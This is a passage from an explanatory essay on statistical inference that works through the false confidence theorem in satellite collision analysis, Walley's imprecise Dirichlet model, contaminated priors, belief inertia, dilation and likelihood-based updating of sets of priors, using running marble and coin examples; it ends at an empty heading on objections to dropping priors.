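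Fisher reached the same distribution in 1930 with his fiducial argument. Before the weighing, the difference between the reading and the true weight has a known distribution. The fiducial argument keeps that distribution after the reading of 70 is seen, which turns a statement about random readings into one about the weight. Neyman refused to take this step. It assumes that the particular reading carries no information about the size of its own error, and the example of the two uniform observations shows that data sometimes carry such information. A person who stacks intervals without considering the distance between those observations will be too confident in some samples and not confident enough in others.

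Pawitan, Lee and Lee (2021), in *Epistemic confidence, the Dutch Book and relevant subsets*, try to establish when a person can reasonably attach the 95% to the interval they have computed. They imagine a betting market of intelligent players who all see the same data. If someone offers bets at a price that ignores useful information, another person can buy them and immediately resell at the market price, making a sure profit on a single sample. Correct coverage doesn't prevent this. Under some technical conditions, however, they prove that a confidence distribution has no relevant subsets if it uses the full likelihood, which includes all the information in the data about the unknown. They think attaching the 95% to the computed interval is reasonable in that case.

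*A frequentist framework of inductive reasoning* (Bickel, 2017) defends confidence distributions with a different game, in which a person must post odds and an opponent chooses what to bet on. Confidence distributions are the only beliefs that minimise the worst-case loss in this game, because their probabilities match the coverage of the corresponding intervals. The result applies to a single unknown quantity and assumes that the person cares about performance over repeated samples, which a Bayesian with a prior may not.

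Because the number of red marbles must be a whole number, stacking the lower Clopper–Pearson limits gives a different distribution from stacking the upper limits. The lower limits give a mean of 1/7 and the upper limits a mean of 2/7, and the mean of 1/4 from a uniform prior lies between them. Stacking therefore still gives a range of beliefs, but a much narrower one than allowing every distribution inside the interval.

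### The false confidence theorem

Confidence distributions and Bayesian posteriors are both ordinary probability distributions, so whatever probability they don't give to a claim goes to the claim being false. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, argue that this is a serious flaw when the data are poor.

Operators of satellites use tracking data to estimate whether two objects will collide. They turn the estimate into a probability distribution over the distance between the objects at their closest approach, then compute the probability that this distance is less than the objects' combined radius R. In a simplified version of the problem, where the tracking error has the same standard deviation S in both relevant directions, the highest probability of collision they can ever compute is

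1 − exp(−R²/(2S²)).

They get this value only when the best estimate is a direct hit. If S is ten times R, it is about 0.5%, so the operators will be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss each other, even if they are about to collide. Tracking errors this large relative to the satellites are normal, since satellites are metres across and the errors are often hundreds of metres. Beyond a certain point, worse tracking lowers the computed risk, which engineers call probability dilution.

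Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't fully solve this. A NASA team treats a collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk. For objects with a combined radius of five metres, Balch and colleagues calculate that no data can trigger this alarm while the tracking error is above about 170 metres. When the error is ten times the combined radius, the alarm detects about 91% of head-on collisions, but at twenty times it detects only 65%.

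By the theorem, this can happen with any ordinary continuous distribution of belief. For any true value, any level of belief below 100% and any frequency below 100%, some false claim receives at least that much belief at least that often. The proof uses a range around the true value that is so narrow that it gets little probability in nearly every sample. The false claim that the truth lies outside this range therefore gets a lot.

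For example, suppose 30% of the marbles are red, and consider the claim that the share is not between 29.95% and 30.05%. The claim is false, but someone with a uniform prior will give it a probability of at least 99.7% whatever the six draws show. More draws would lower that figure, but a narrower range would restore it.

Switching from Bayesian to fiducial methods doesn't help. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) points out that the usual distribution in the satellite problem is at once a flat-prior posterior, a fiducial distribution and a confidence distribution.

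### Beliefs that do not add up to 1

Balch and colleagues propose a different standard, which they call the Martin–Liu validity criterion. A false claim should receive a belief of 95% or more in at most 5% of samples, 99% or more in at most 1%, and so on for every level. No ordinary continuous distribution can meet this standard for all claims. A 95% confidence interval can, if a person gives 95% belief to any claim that is true throughout the interval and no belief to any other claim. Belief in a claim and belief in its opposite can then add up to less than 100%, with the rest left uncommitted.

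For satellites, this means drawing a three-dimensional confidence region around each predicted position and moving a satellite if the regions overlap. With 99.9% regions and some assumptions about the tracking errors, Balch and colleagues calculate that this policy would cap the probability of a collision at about 0.23%. Overlap means only that the data haven't ruled out a collision, which may still be unlikely, so they advise collecting more data before moving a satellite if there is time.

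A single interval gives crude beliefs. Martin has since developed a finer method called possibilistic inferential models, described in a 2025 review of the same name. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) applies it to repeated draws like those in the marble example. Each possible share gets a "possibility" between 0 and 1, which is the probability, if that share were the true one, of getting a result that fits it no better than the actual result does. This possibility is a p-value. A result's fit to a share is its probability under that share, divided by its probability under the share that makes it most probable.

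If half the marbles are red, one red in six draws fits as badly as five reds, and zero or six reds fit worse. These four results have a combined probability of 14/64, so a share of 1/2 has a possibility of 0.22. A share of 1/6 fits perfectly and has a possibility of 1. The possibility of a broader claim is the highest possibility of any share that would make it true, not the sum, as it would be with probabilities. "At least half the marbles are red" therefore also has a possibility of 0.22. The belief in a claim is 1 minus the possibility of its opposite, so "fewer than half are red" has a belief of 0.78.

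The table compares the methods after one red marble in six draws. Where there are two numbers, they are the lowest and highest probabilities the method allows.

| Method | "Fewer than half the marbles are red" | "The share of red is not between 29.95% and 30.05%" |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution inside the Clopper–Pearson interval | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Stacked intervals | 0.89 to 0.98 | 0.998 to 0.999 |
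| Uniform prior | 0.94 | 0.998 |
| Possibilistic model | 0.78 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |

The possibilistic model avoids the near-certainty in the last column because a share of 30% fits the draws fairly well, and the many other shares that also fit fairly well can't add up to outweigh it. The model still substantially supports the claim that red is in the minority. The shares with a possibility above 0.05 form a 95% confidence interval from about 0.009 to 0.63, slightly narrower than the Clopper–Pearson interval.

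The model can also produce a single estimate without a prior, by choosing the value with the smallest worst-case expected error. Martin and colleagues use this estimate to answer Laplace's sunrise question. After ten blue marbles in a row, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 0.92 that the next marble is blue, while another standard prior, from Harold Jeffreys, gives 0.95. They object that two priors meant to express ignorance shouldn't give different answers. Their estimate generally falls between the two. It is also the mean of a probability distribution that the model allows, though this distribution need not be the posterior from any prior. They acknowledge that the method currently assumes no prior knowledge, which is rarely realistic, and work on including such knowledge continues.

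### How much the theorem shows

One objection is that hardly anyone would be misled by a high probability that the share lies outside the narrow range around 30%, because nobody had a reason to single out that range. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts have to check case by case whether false confidence affects any claim of practical interest. It does in the satellite problem, because "the satellites will collide" is itself a claim about a very small region.

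A Bayesian can also question the standard. The theorem concerns how often the method would miss a given truth, such as an impending collision. But most close encounters don't end in collision. If the prior matches how often satellites really pass at each distance, then 99.5% of the encounters that get a 99.5% probability of safety will be safe. An operator can weigh the other 0.5% against the cost of losing a satellite. The Bayesian is counting errors among all encounters judged safe, while the theorem counts them among encounters that will end in collision. The Bayesian defence depends on the accuracy of the prior, and a flat prior chosen for convenience isn't based on observed frequencies. Balch and colleagues themselves note that a posterior based on real frequencies might count as an ordinary frequency.

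*Efficiency of Valid Inferential Models* (2026) states that ordinary probabilities cannot have reliable error rates for every possible claim, so one has to either accept imprecise beliefs or limit the claims for which one promises reliability. Limited reliability is enough for many purposes. In the scale example, the normal curve around 70 kilograms is fully reliable for claims of the form "the weight is below 72" and fails only for claims such as "the weight is not within a gram of 70.3".

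Validity also doesn't solve the problem of relevant subsets. The range between two uniform observations is a 50% confidence interval for θ, so giving 50% belief to the claim that θ lies inside it satisfies the Martin–Liu criterion. But when the observations are 0.1 apart, the interval contains θ only 11% of the time. Balch and colleagues concede that a method can have good error rates and still give plainly unreasonable answers for particular data.

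## What happens when a whole set of priors is updated?

A Bayesian who knows nothing about the bag still has to start from some prior, and the standard choices give different answers. After the six draws, the probability that the next marble is red is 1/4 with the uniform prior and 1/6 with Haldane's. Instead of picking one prior, a person can start from a set of them, update each by Bayes' rule and report the range of answers.

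### Why refuse to pick one prior?

Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin, which may be bent, has never been tossed. A person with a uniform prior gives each coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads next, despite having far more evidence about the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes how a set of probabilities can record this difference. The tested coin gets a probability of about 1/2, and the untested coin gets every probability from 0 to 1.

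Defenders of a single prior answer that the difference appears once more evidence comes in. If each coin lands heads on its next toss, the probability of heads on the toss after that rises to about 0.505 for the tested coin and 0.67 for the other. That is right, but it doesn't explain why someone would rather bet on the tested coin now.

Daniel Ellsberg gave the best-known example of this preference in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and on "not red" than on "not blue". No single distribution fits both choices, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the opposite. The choices make sense for someone who lets the probability of blue range from 0 to 2/3 and compares bets by their worst case. The lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and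 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "not red" and 1/3 for "not blue". Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer an explanation that keeps a single distribution. In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may have an advantage, and people may carry that suspicion over to the urn.

A single probability also makes it hard to decline a bet. Someone who gives red a probability of 0.25 expects to gain by buying a ticket that pays one dollar on red for less than 25 cents, or by selling one for more. A person with almost no evidence may reasonably want to neither buy nor sell.

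### Updating each prior separately

Let M be the set of priors. Bayes' rule turns each prior π in M into a posterior, and the lower and upper probabilities of a claim A are the smallest and largest values that these posteriors give it:

lower P(A | data) = minimum of π(A | data) over all π in M

upper P(A | data) = maximum of π(A | data) over all π in M.

The upper probability of a claim is 1 minus the lower probability of its opposite. In the tea-tasting case, priors of 1/100 and 1/3 for the lady's skill led to posteriors of 0.07 and 0.79. Someone who admits every prior between those two therefore has a lower probability of 0.07 and an upper probability of 0.79 after the tasting. Both ends have risen, but the range is more than twice as wide as before, so evidence can widen a set of beliefs.

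Statisticians differ over what the members of the set stand for. In robust Bayesian analysis, each member is a prior that might be right, and the range of conclusions shows how much depends on the choice of prior. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, chooses the set as a whole for the cautious conclusions it gives, without assuming that any prior in it is plausible. Under Liang's definition, each prior still yields its own learning rule, so an analyst who uses one of Walley's sets to describe a population may include beliefs that hardly anyone would hold.

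### The imprecise Dirichlet model

The most cautious set contains every possible prior, but nobody can learn anything from it. It includes priors that put all their probability on a single share of red, and Bayes' rule never changes those, so the range of probabilities that the next marble is red stays at 0 to 1 however many marbles are drawn. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains Walley's practical solution, a smaller "near-ignorance" set that still leaves the first prediction completely open but allows learning afterwards.

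Walley built his set from Dirichlet distributions, which extend the Beta distribution to more than two categories. With only red and not red, a Beta prior with total weight s and mean t is proportional to

θ^(st − 1) × (1 − θ)^(s(1 − t) − 1).

Multiplying by the likelihood of k reds in n draws, θ^k × (1 − θ)^(n − k), adds k to the first exponent and n − k to the second. The posterior is another Beta distribution, with total weight n + s and mean

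(k + st)/(n + s).

This is Carnap's formula with s in place of λ and a starting value of t instead of 1/2. The prior acts like s imaginary marbles, of which a share t are red. The imprecise Dirichlet model fixes s and lets t take any value between 0 and 1. As t approaches 0, none of the imaginary marbles are red, and as it approaches 1, they all are. The probability that the next marble is red therefore ranges from

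k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s).

Before the first draw, the probability of red ranges from 0 to 1. After six draws with one red marble, it ranges from 1/8 to 3/8 if s is 2, and from 1/7 to 2/7 if s is 1. With s at 2, a cautious bettor would pay at most 12.5 cents for a one-dollar ticket on red, sell one for no less than 37.5 cents, and neither buy nor sell at prices in between.

Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, gives an equivalent description without priors. When s is 2, each of the six real marbles carries a weight of 1/8, so blue gets 3/8, green 2/8 and red 1/8. The remaining 2/8 is not assigned to any colour. A colour's lower probability is its own weight, and its upper probability is that weight plus the unassigned 2/8.

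### What s does

The two bounds are s/(n + s) apart, so it takes s draws to halve the initial range. The table shows the bounds for red after six draws with one red marble and after sixty draws with ten.

| s | After 6 draws (1 red) | After 60 draws (10 red) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.13 to 0.38 | 0.16 to 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.06 to 0.69 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.01 to 0.95 | 0.06 to 0.69 |

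If s is close to 0, the model approaches Haldane's prior and learns too fast. After a single blue marble, even the lower probability of another blue one is close to 1. If s grows without limit, the range goes back to 0 to 1 whatever the draws, so the data no longer affect beliefs.

Walley suggested setting s to 1 or 2. The usual argument is that the range of answers should include those from reasonable single priors without being much wider. A prior that Wilfred Perks proposed in 1947 spreads one imaginary marble evenly over all the colours, so s must be at least 1 to include it. The uniform prior adds one imaginary marble per colour, so including it requires an s of 2 with two colours but 50 with fifty, which would make learning very slow. Bernard doesn't think the model has to include the uniform prior when there are many categories, because that prior's answers then depend too much on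 how someone has defined the categories. He leans towards 2 in such cases, partly because, if the outcomes are numbers within known limits, the set with s at 2 includes, as a limiting case, a prior that treats every possible average as equally probable. In 2006 he still considered the choice of s unsettled.

The formula for the width applies to the probability that the next marble is red. The probabilities of other claims can keep a wide range for many more draws. Bernard considers a hundred draws with no successes, which here means no red marbles. With s at 1, the probability that at most one marble in a thousand is red then runs from about 0.10 to 1. A hundred non-red marbles are very likely whether the share of red is zero or slightly above one in a thousand, so the draws hardly distinguish these cases.

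### Requirements that single priors fail

In his 1996 paper, Walley considered cases where people can't list the possible outcomes in advance, such as drawing from an unknown bag. He argued that the probability of red shouldn't depend on how someone sorts the other colours, or on whether they divide red into scarlet and crimson, and called this the representation invariance principle. Laplace's rule violates it, because the probability it gives red changes when blue and green count as separate categories. The imprecise Dirichlet model gives red the same range of probabilities however people sort the colours, because merging two categories of a Dirichlet distribution adds their weights and leaves the total at s.

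Someone who uses Perks' prior but can't decide on the categories ends up with the same range as Walley's model with s at 1. If red is one of a huge number of categories, it gets almost none of the prior's single imaginary marble, and the answer is close to 1/7. If red itself divides into a huge number of shades and everything else counts as one category, red gets almost all of the marble, and the answer is close to 2/7. Varying the categories in the same way with the uniform prior gives a range from 0 to 1.

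Another requirement is the likelihood principle, which is that conclusions should depend on the data only through the likelihood. Frequentist tests don't satisfy it, as Walley's 2002 paper illustrates with the same six marbles. Suppose someone tests whether at least half the marbles are red. The p-value is 7/64, or 0.109, if they planned to draw six marbles, and 1/32, or 0.031, if they planned to stop at the first red one. Their plan doesn't affect the likelihood, so it doesn't affect the bounds in Walley's model.

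Bernard finds that none of the standard single priors meets every requirement. Only Haldane's prior satisfies representation invariance, but because it is improper, the bets it recommends can be incoherent. Jeffreys' prior depends on the plan for when to stop collecting data, which violates the likelihood principle. The imprecise Dirichlet model is also coherent, meaning roughly that bets at its lower and upper probabilities never contradict one another or add up to a certain loss.

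### An exact link with confidence intervals

With s at 1, the two extreme posteriors after one red in six are Beta(1, 6), from t near 0, and Beta(2, 5), from t near 1. Beta(1, 6) gives the share of red a probability of

1 − (1 − x)⁶

of being below x. This is also the probability of drawing at least one red marble in six when the share is x. Beta(2, 5) gives the share a probability of

(1 − x)⁶ + 6x(1 − x)⁵

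of being above x, which is the probability of drawing at most one red marble. These are the expressions that define the Clopper–Pearson interval, so its ends, 0.004 and 0.64, are the lower 2.5% point of one extreme posterior and the upper 2.5% point of the other. Every posterior in the set gives it a probability of at least 95%.

The same identity applies to tests. The one-sided p-value for "at least half the marbles are red" is 0.109, which is also the probability of that claim under Beta(2, 5). The lower probability that at most half are red is therefore 1 minus the p-value, or 0.891. The upper probability, from Beta(1, 6), is 0.984. Combining the Clopper–Pearson limits for every confidence level gives the same two distributions.

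Bernard traces the link to a 1964 paper by the statistician A. R. Thatcher on predicting future draws. Thatcher found that one prior reproduces the lower confidence limit and another reproduces the upper limit, but no single prior reproduces both. He suggested that no longer insisting on a single prior might solve the problem. Walley later proved that the upper probability with s at 1 is never below the one-sided p-value for any "monotone" stopping rule. A rule is monotone if an experiment that stops at some counts would also have stopped at any larger ones. Both plans for the six marbles are monotone, and the upper probability of 0.109 equals the first plan's p-value and is more cautious than the second's.

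The guarantee covers one-sided claims and equal-tailed intervals, but not every claim. All the posteriors in the set are continuous, so the false confidence theorem applies to each, and some false claims still get a lower probability close to 1.

### Contaminated priors

Someone who mostly trusts one prior can allow for having got it partly wrong. The ε-contamination class, which Peter Huber studied in 1973, contains every prior of the form

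(1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where π₀ is the trusted prior, q can be any distribution, and ε is the amount of error the person considers possible. In *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, Berger and Berliner (1986) worked out the range of posterior probabilities for this class and for narrower ones, in which the contamination or the whole prior must have a single peak.

To make a claim A as probable as possible after seeing the data, we put all of q on the value that has the highest likelihood among those that make A true. Let m be the average likelihood under π₀, m(A) the part of that average that comes from values in A, and L(A) the highest likelihood in A. With r = ε/(1 − ε), the bounds are

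upper P(A | data) = [m(A) + r L(A)]/[m + r L(A)]

lower P(A | data) = m(A)/[m + r L(not A)].

With the uniform prior for the marbles and an ε of 0.1, the probability that at least half are red ranges from 0.048 to 0.126 over the class, compared with 0.063 under the uniform prior alone. The probability that the next marble is red ranges from 0.22 to 0.27. This range is much narrower than in Walley's model because the uniform prior still has 90% of the weight in every prior in the class.

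Walley found that an ε slightly above one half gives the class a frequentist guarantee under very general conditions, whatever the trusted prior. With ε at 10/19, a true claim gets an upper probability of 5% or less in at most 5% of samples, and the same holds for every level α up to 10%. This is because a true value of the unknown can have an upper probability of α or less only if its likelihood is at most α/[r(1 − α)] times m. Since m sums to 1 over all possible data sets, such data sets have a total probability of at most α/[r(1 − α)] when that value is true. With ε at 10/19, r is 10/9, and this bound is at most α for any α up to 10%.

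The class therefore meets the Martin–Liu criterion for beliefs of 90% or more. It can do so because some of its priors put a lump of probability on a single share. The class gives a lower probability of 0.30 to the claim that the share is not between 29.95% and 30.05%, whereas the uniform prior alone gives it 0.998.

The guarantee makes the conclusions very cautious. The upper probability that at least half the marbles are red is 0.458, compared with 0.109 in the imprecise Dirichlet model with s = 1. Walley also considers a clinical trial in which the experimental treatment succeeded in all 11 patients who received it and the control treatment failed in its only patient. Published p-values for this result ranged from 0.00049 to 0.62, depending on the test. The upper probability that the control is at least as good is 0.47 with the contaminated priors and 0.083 with a separate imprecise Dirichlet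 model (s = 1) for each group. A uniform prior gives 0.011, and Walley considers that unreasonably strong evidence from a trial with one control patient.

### Normal priors with a range of means

For measurements such as weights, a natural set consists of normal priors with the same standard deviation τ and any mean m between two limits a and b. If n readings have an average of x̄ and normal errors with standard deviation σ, the posterior from each prior is also normal, with mean

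(nτ²x̄ + σ²m)/(nτ² + σ²).

The posterior means therefore cover a range of width

(b − a)σ²/(nτ² + σ²).

Suppose the scale with an error of 1 kilogram shows 70, the priors have a standard deviation τ of 2, and their means range from 60 to 80. The posterior means then range from 68 to 72, and the probability that the object weighs less than 71 kilograms ranges from 0.13 to almost 1. After ten readings with an average of 70, the posterior means range only from 69.8 to 70.2, and that probability is at least 0.99 under every prior in the set.

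This works only if the prior means have limits. If m can be any number, so can the posterior mean, however many readings there are. The share of red marbles must lie between 0 and 1, but a weight has no natural upper limit. Walley's bounded derivative model limits the steepness of each prior instead of its mean. The density may rise or fall by at most a factor of e^c per unit, where c is a number the person chooses. For normal readings, the posterior mean then lies between x̄ − cσ²/n and x̄ + cσ²/n. With c at 1, the mean could be any number before the first reading, but a single reading of 70 narrows the range to 69–71.

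### Objections and replies

Anyone who uses a set of priors must still choose the set, and the results above show how much depends on that choice. In the sceptical talk *Imprecise probability for statistical problems*, Cattaneo calls the choice of s difficult and points out that the outcome is neither a point estimate nor an interval of the usual kind. Walley's reasons for using Dirichlet distributions, as Bernard lists them, are partly practical. They are easy to update, they behave well when categories merge, and the family already includes the most common priors for ignorance. Walley adds that mixtures of Dirichlet distributions can approximate any prior, which is true of the whole family but not when s is fixed. With s at 2, no mixture gives a probability above 1/3 that exactly one of the first two marbles is red, whereas a person certain that half the marbles are red gives it 1/2.

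So the model isn't completely uninformative even before the first draw. The lower probability that the second marble matches the first is 1/(1 + s), which is 1/3 when s = 2 and 1/2 when s = 1, even if the bag could hold thousands of colours. Several statisticians who commented on Walley's 1996 paper thought this was too high.

The choice of possible values also matters when the categories are numbers. The five invented house sales had a mean price of $280,000. With s = 2, the lowest expected price for the next house comes from adding two imaginary sales at the lowest possible price, and the highest comes from adding two at the highest possible price. If prices must lie between $100,000 and $1,000,000, the expected price ranges from about $229,000 to $486,000. Raising the maximum to $2,000,000 moves the top of that range to about $771,000, even with the same sales data.

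*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013), about engineering failures that affect several components at once, concludes that the model with s at 2 learns too fast when a category has no observations. For example, after fifty draws without a red marble, the upper probability of red is already below 4%. The paper proposes using prior knowledge to limit t and letting s vary over an interval as well.

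Letting s vary also helps when the data contradict the prior. Suppose someone expects between 40% and 60% of the marbles to be red. If s is fixed at 8, the range of probabilities that the next marble is red is 0.11 wide whether one or three of the six draws are red, even though one red is much more surprising than three. If s can be anything from 1 to 8, the width is still 0.11 after three reds but grows to 0.21 after one. The normal priors above have the same weakness as a fixed s. If the scale shows 90 instead of 70, the posterior means run from 84 to 88, which is no wider than before.

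Coolen and Augustin (2005), in *Learning from multinomial data*, avoid both priors and s. They picture the process as a spinning arrow on a wheel, where each colour occupies a single unbroken segment of unknown size. Six draws become six lines that divide the wheel into equal slices, and the next spin is equally likely to land in any slice. Lines of the same colour must be next to each other, so a slice between two blue lines is certainly blue, while a slice between a blue line and a green one could be either, or a colour nobody has seen. If the draws include at least two colours, a colour seen k times in n draws has a probability between

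(k − 1)/n and (k + 1)/n.

The lower and upper probabilities are 0 and 1/3 for red, 1/6 and 1/2 for green, and 1/3 and 2/3 for blue. A colour's lower probability stays at 0 until the colour has appeared twice, which resolves the complaint about the second marble. The upper probability that the next marble has a new colour depends on the variety of colours so far. It is 1/2 after these six draws and would be 1 if all six had been different colours. Walley's model with s = 2 gives 1/4 in both cases.

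This method violates Walley's invariance principle. Suppose three draws give yellow, blue and white. The probability that the next marble is red or yellow ranges from 0 to 1 if we record all three colours separately, but only from 0 to 2/3 if we group blue and white as "other". Coolen and Augustin reject the principle for ranges of probabilities. They argue that a more detailed record lets us answer more detailed questions, and that some loss of precision is natural, as when a statistician adds parameters to a model. They concede that the imprecise Dirichlet model can easily include prior knowledge and handles a far wider range of questions than their own method, which covers only future observations.

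## Can a set of priors fail to learn, and should priors that predicted badly be dropped?

Walley's model learns from the marbles because it fixes s, the number of imaginary marbles in each prior. Without a limit on s, the set contains every Beta prior, and the probability that the next marble is red still ranges from 0 to 1 after any number of draws. Philosophers call this failure to learn belief inertia.

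### Belief inertia

Each Beta prior learns on its own, since enough draws bring its posterior mean as close as we like to the true share. The set as a whole doesn't learn, because for any sample it contains a prior stubborn enough to resist it. Suppose 500 marbles in 1,000 draws are red. A prior worth 8,000 imaginary marbles, 95% of them red, still gives the next marble a probability of

(500 + 7,600)/(1,000 + 8,000) = 0.9

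of being red. After a million draws, half of them red, a prior worth eight million imaginary marbles gives the same answer.

Excluding priors that make one colour almost certain does not solve the problem, as Vallinder proves in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*. The philosopher James Joyce had mentioned this option without endorsing it. If the prior means can lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8, the posterior means still cover at least that range after any sample. Vallinder suggests instead that neither parameter of the Beta distribution may exceed the other by more than a given factor, but this also only limits the prior mean, so the same theorem applies.

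*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) attributes the failure to learn to the size of s. If s has a maximum, the set learns even when its prior means range from 0 to 1, as in the imprecise Dirichlet model. Bradley thinks the maximum should reflect how much risk of error a person accepts in exchange for learning faster, and doubts that rationality requires any particular value.

Joyce accepted inertia. If you know nothing about a coin's bias, he argued, you also don't know how the tosses should change your opinion: "You cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance". Vallinder argues that Joyce's view leads to inertia for almost every claim, not just for a single strange coin, where it seems reasonable. Joyce uses sets of priors so that beliefs never go beyond the evidence, so the set must include every distribution compatible with the evidence. Before there is any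 evidence, that requirement excludes very little. Knowledge about chances restricts only conditional probabilities, such as the probability of heads given that the coin is fair. Almost every claim therefore starts with a range of 0 to 1, and in practice keeps it until the evidence proves or disproves the claim. Vallinder gives the example of whether a friend who loves spicy food will have an extraordinarily hot curry tonight. A probability of 0.001 seems too low and 0.9 too high, but Joyce's view would have to allow both.

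To avoid this problem, people must be allowed to choose a narrower set of priors, which means going beyond the evidence, as someone with a single prior does. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* makes a similar point about a proposal to keep all probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1, since the evidence doesn't determine how far away. It recommends Henry Kyburg's theory of probability instead to people who want their beliefs to depend on evidence alone. The objection is strong against Joyce's reason for using sets, but it doesn't apply to Walley, who chose his set for the conclusions it gives.

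### Dilation

A set of priors can also lose precision that it had at the start. Martin discusses an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman, in which someone tosses a fair coin and a boxer fights a wrestler. Heads has a probability of 1/2 under every prior in the set, while the boxer's chance of winning, y, can be anything from 0 to 1. Assume for now that the coin and the fight are independent. A witness then reports only that the results "match", meaning that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or the coin landed tails and the boxer lost. By Bayes' rule,

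P(heads | match) = ½y/[½y + ½(1 − y)] = y.

The probability of heads now ranges from 0 to 1. If the witness reports that the results don't match, the probability of heads is 1 − y, which has the same range. Either report therefore turns a precise 1/2 into complete uncertainty, and the person knows this in advance. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of this effect, called dilation, in 1993.

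Eva and Stern explain in *Comparative Opinion Loss* why many philosophers find it troubling. Under Bas van Fraassen's Reflection principle, people who know what they will believe once they have more evidence should believe it already. Here they would have to give up the probability of 1/2 for a coin they know to be fair.

Dilation can also make free information unwelcome. Suppose a person judges bets by the lowest probability of winning that any of their priors gives, and can pay 40 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads. Before the witness reports, they value the ticket at 50 cents and would buy it, but after either report they would value it at nothing and refuse it. If they foresee this, they will pay up to 10 cents to avoid hearing the witness before they decide. By contrast, I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single prior who maximises expected utility never has a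 reason to refuse free information.

Defenders of sets reply that the report is evidence about the coin. If the boxer wins nine fights in ten, a reported match makes heads 90% probable, and if he wins one in ten, it makes heads 10% probable. Someone who knows nothing about the boxer has learned something relevant but can't tell whether it favors heads or tails. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, show that the report couldn't dilate the probability of heads if the two were independent under every prior in the set. In their view, the most sensational examples seem paradoxical because they leave unclear whether the events are independent. This explains the wide range well, but the person would still pay not to hear the witness.

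Eva and Stern find a similar loss of opinion in people who only compare claims, with judgements such as "I am at least as confident in rain as in snow", if those judgements follow some basic principles. So the problem does not come only from using sets of numbers.

Stewart and Nielsen (2022), in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, measure overall disagreement within a set by the largest gap between the probabilities that two members give to the same event. They call it distention when this gap grows whatever the outcome of an experiment. The coin example has dilation without distention, because some members of the set already disagreed completely about the fight, and the report only extends their disagreement to the coin. In another of their examples, the experiment doesn't dilate any event, but the largest gap rises from 0.10 to either 0.17 or 0.11, depending on the outcome.

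Another response is to update by Dempster's rule instead, which divides the highest probability that the claim and the report are both true by the highest probability of the report. If the person also knows nothing about how the coin and the fight might be connected, the probability of heads stays at 1/2. But the boxer's chance of winning also becomes exactly 1/2, whichever report the person gets, so complete ignorance about the fight turns into a precise probability. Martin shows that updating every prior never has this effect and always avoids a sure loss, while Dempster's rule doesn't guarantee either.

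The odd result about the boxer arises because, in this example, Dempster's rule keeps only the priors that made the report certain. If the fight and the coin toss are reported to match, the rule keeps the priors under which the boxer wins exactly when the coin lands heads, so his chance of winning must also be 1/2. If they are reported not to match, it keeps the priors under which he wins exactly when the coin lands tails.

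### Three ways to use the data against a prior

Bayes' rule compares the values of θ within each prior, but it doesn't compare one prior with another. A prior that predicted the data badly therefore counts as much as one that predicted them well. In Walley's model with s = 2, the limits after the six draws, 1/8 and 3/8, even come from the priors that predicted badly, because they gave red a probability near 0 or near 1.

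For s = 2, a prior with mean t gives the six draws a probability of

2t(2 − 2t)(3 − 2t)(4 − 2t)(5 − 2t)(6 − 2t)/5040.

We can treat this as the likelihood of the prior. It peaks at 0.032 when t is about 0.28, and is only 0.003 when t is 0.01. We can use this likelihood in several ways.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maximum-likelihood updating in 1993. It keeps only the priors with the highest likelihood, then applies Bayes' rule to them.

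Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, keep every prior whose likelihood is at least a fraction c of the highest. If c is close to 0, they keep nearly every prior, and if c is 1, they keep only those with the highest likelihood.

*Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs* (Cheng, 2019) blends each prior with the one that predicted best, instead of imposing a cutoff. Giving the best prior no weight means updating every prior, and giving it all the weight is maximum-likelihood updating. With a weight in between, a prior that predicted badly has little influence, because Bayes' rule weights the two parts of the blend by how well they predicted. Cheng also lets the weight depend on what happened, since subjects in an experiment didn't treat all news alike.

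The table shows the probability that the next marble is red, for Walley's set and for the set of every possible prior.

| Rule | Walley's set (s = 2) | Every possible prior |
|---|---|---|
| Update every prior | 0.125 to 0.375 | 0 to 1 |
| Keep priors with at least half the highest likelihood | 0.14 to 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.39 |
| Blend each prior equally with the best | 0.18 to 0.22 | 0.12 to 0.24 |
| Keep only the best prior | 0.19 | 0.17 |

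With these rules, even a person who starts from every possible prior can learn. If the threshold is one half, seeing ten reds in sixty draws narrows their range of probabilities for red to 0.12–0.23.

If the set contains every possible prior, maximum-likelihood updating (the right-hand column) gives the same belief as adopting the frequentist maximum likelihood estimate. The prior with the highest likelihood puts all its probability on that estimate, a share of 1/6.

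The threshold works like a frequentist test applied to priors. A prior that puts all its probability on one share is kept if that share has at least c times the highest likelihood. As Epstein and Schneider point out, this is a likelihood-ratio test of that share, with −2 log c as the critical value of the chi-squared distribution. A conventional 5% test corresponds to a c of about 0.15. For the six draws, this threshold keeps shares from about 0.01 to 0.55, an approximate 95% confidence interval. In large samples, a threshold of one half would reject the true share about 24% of the time, rather than 5%.

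### Objections to dropping priors

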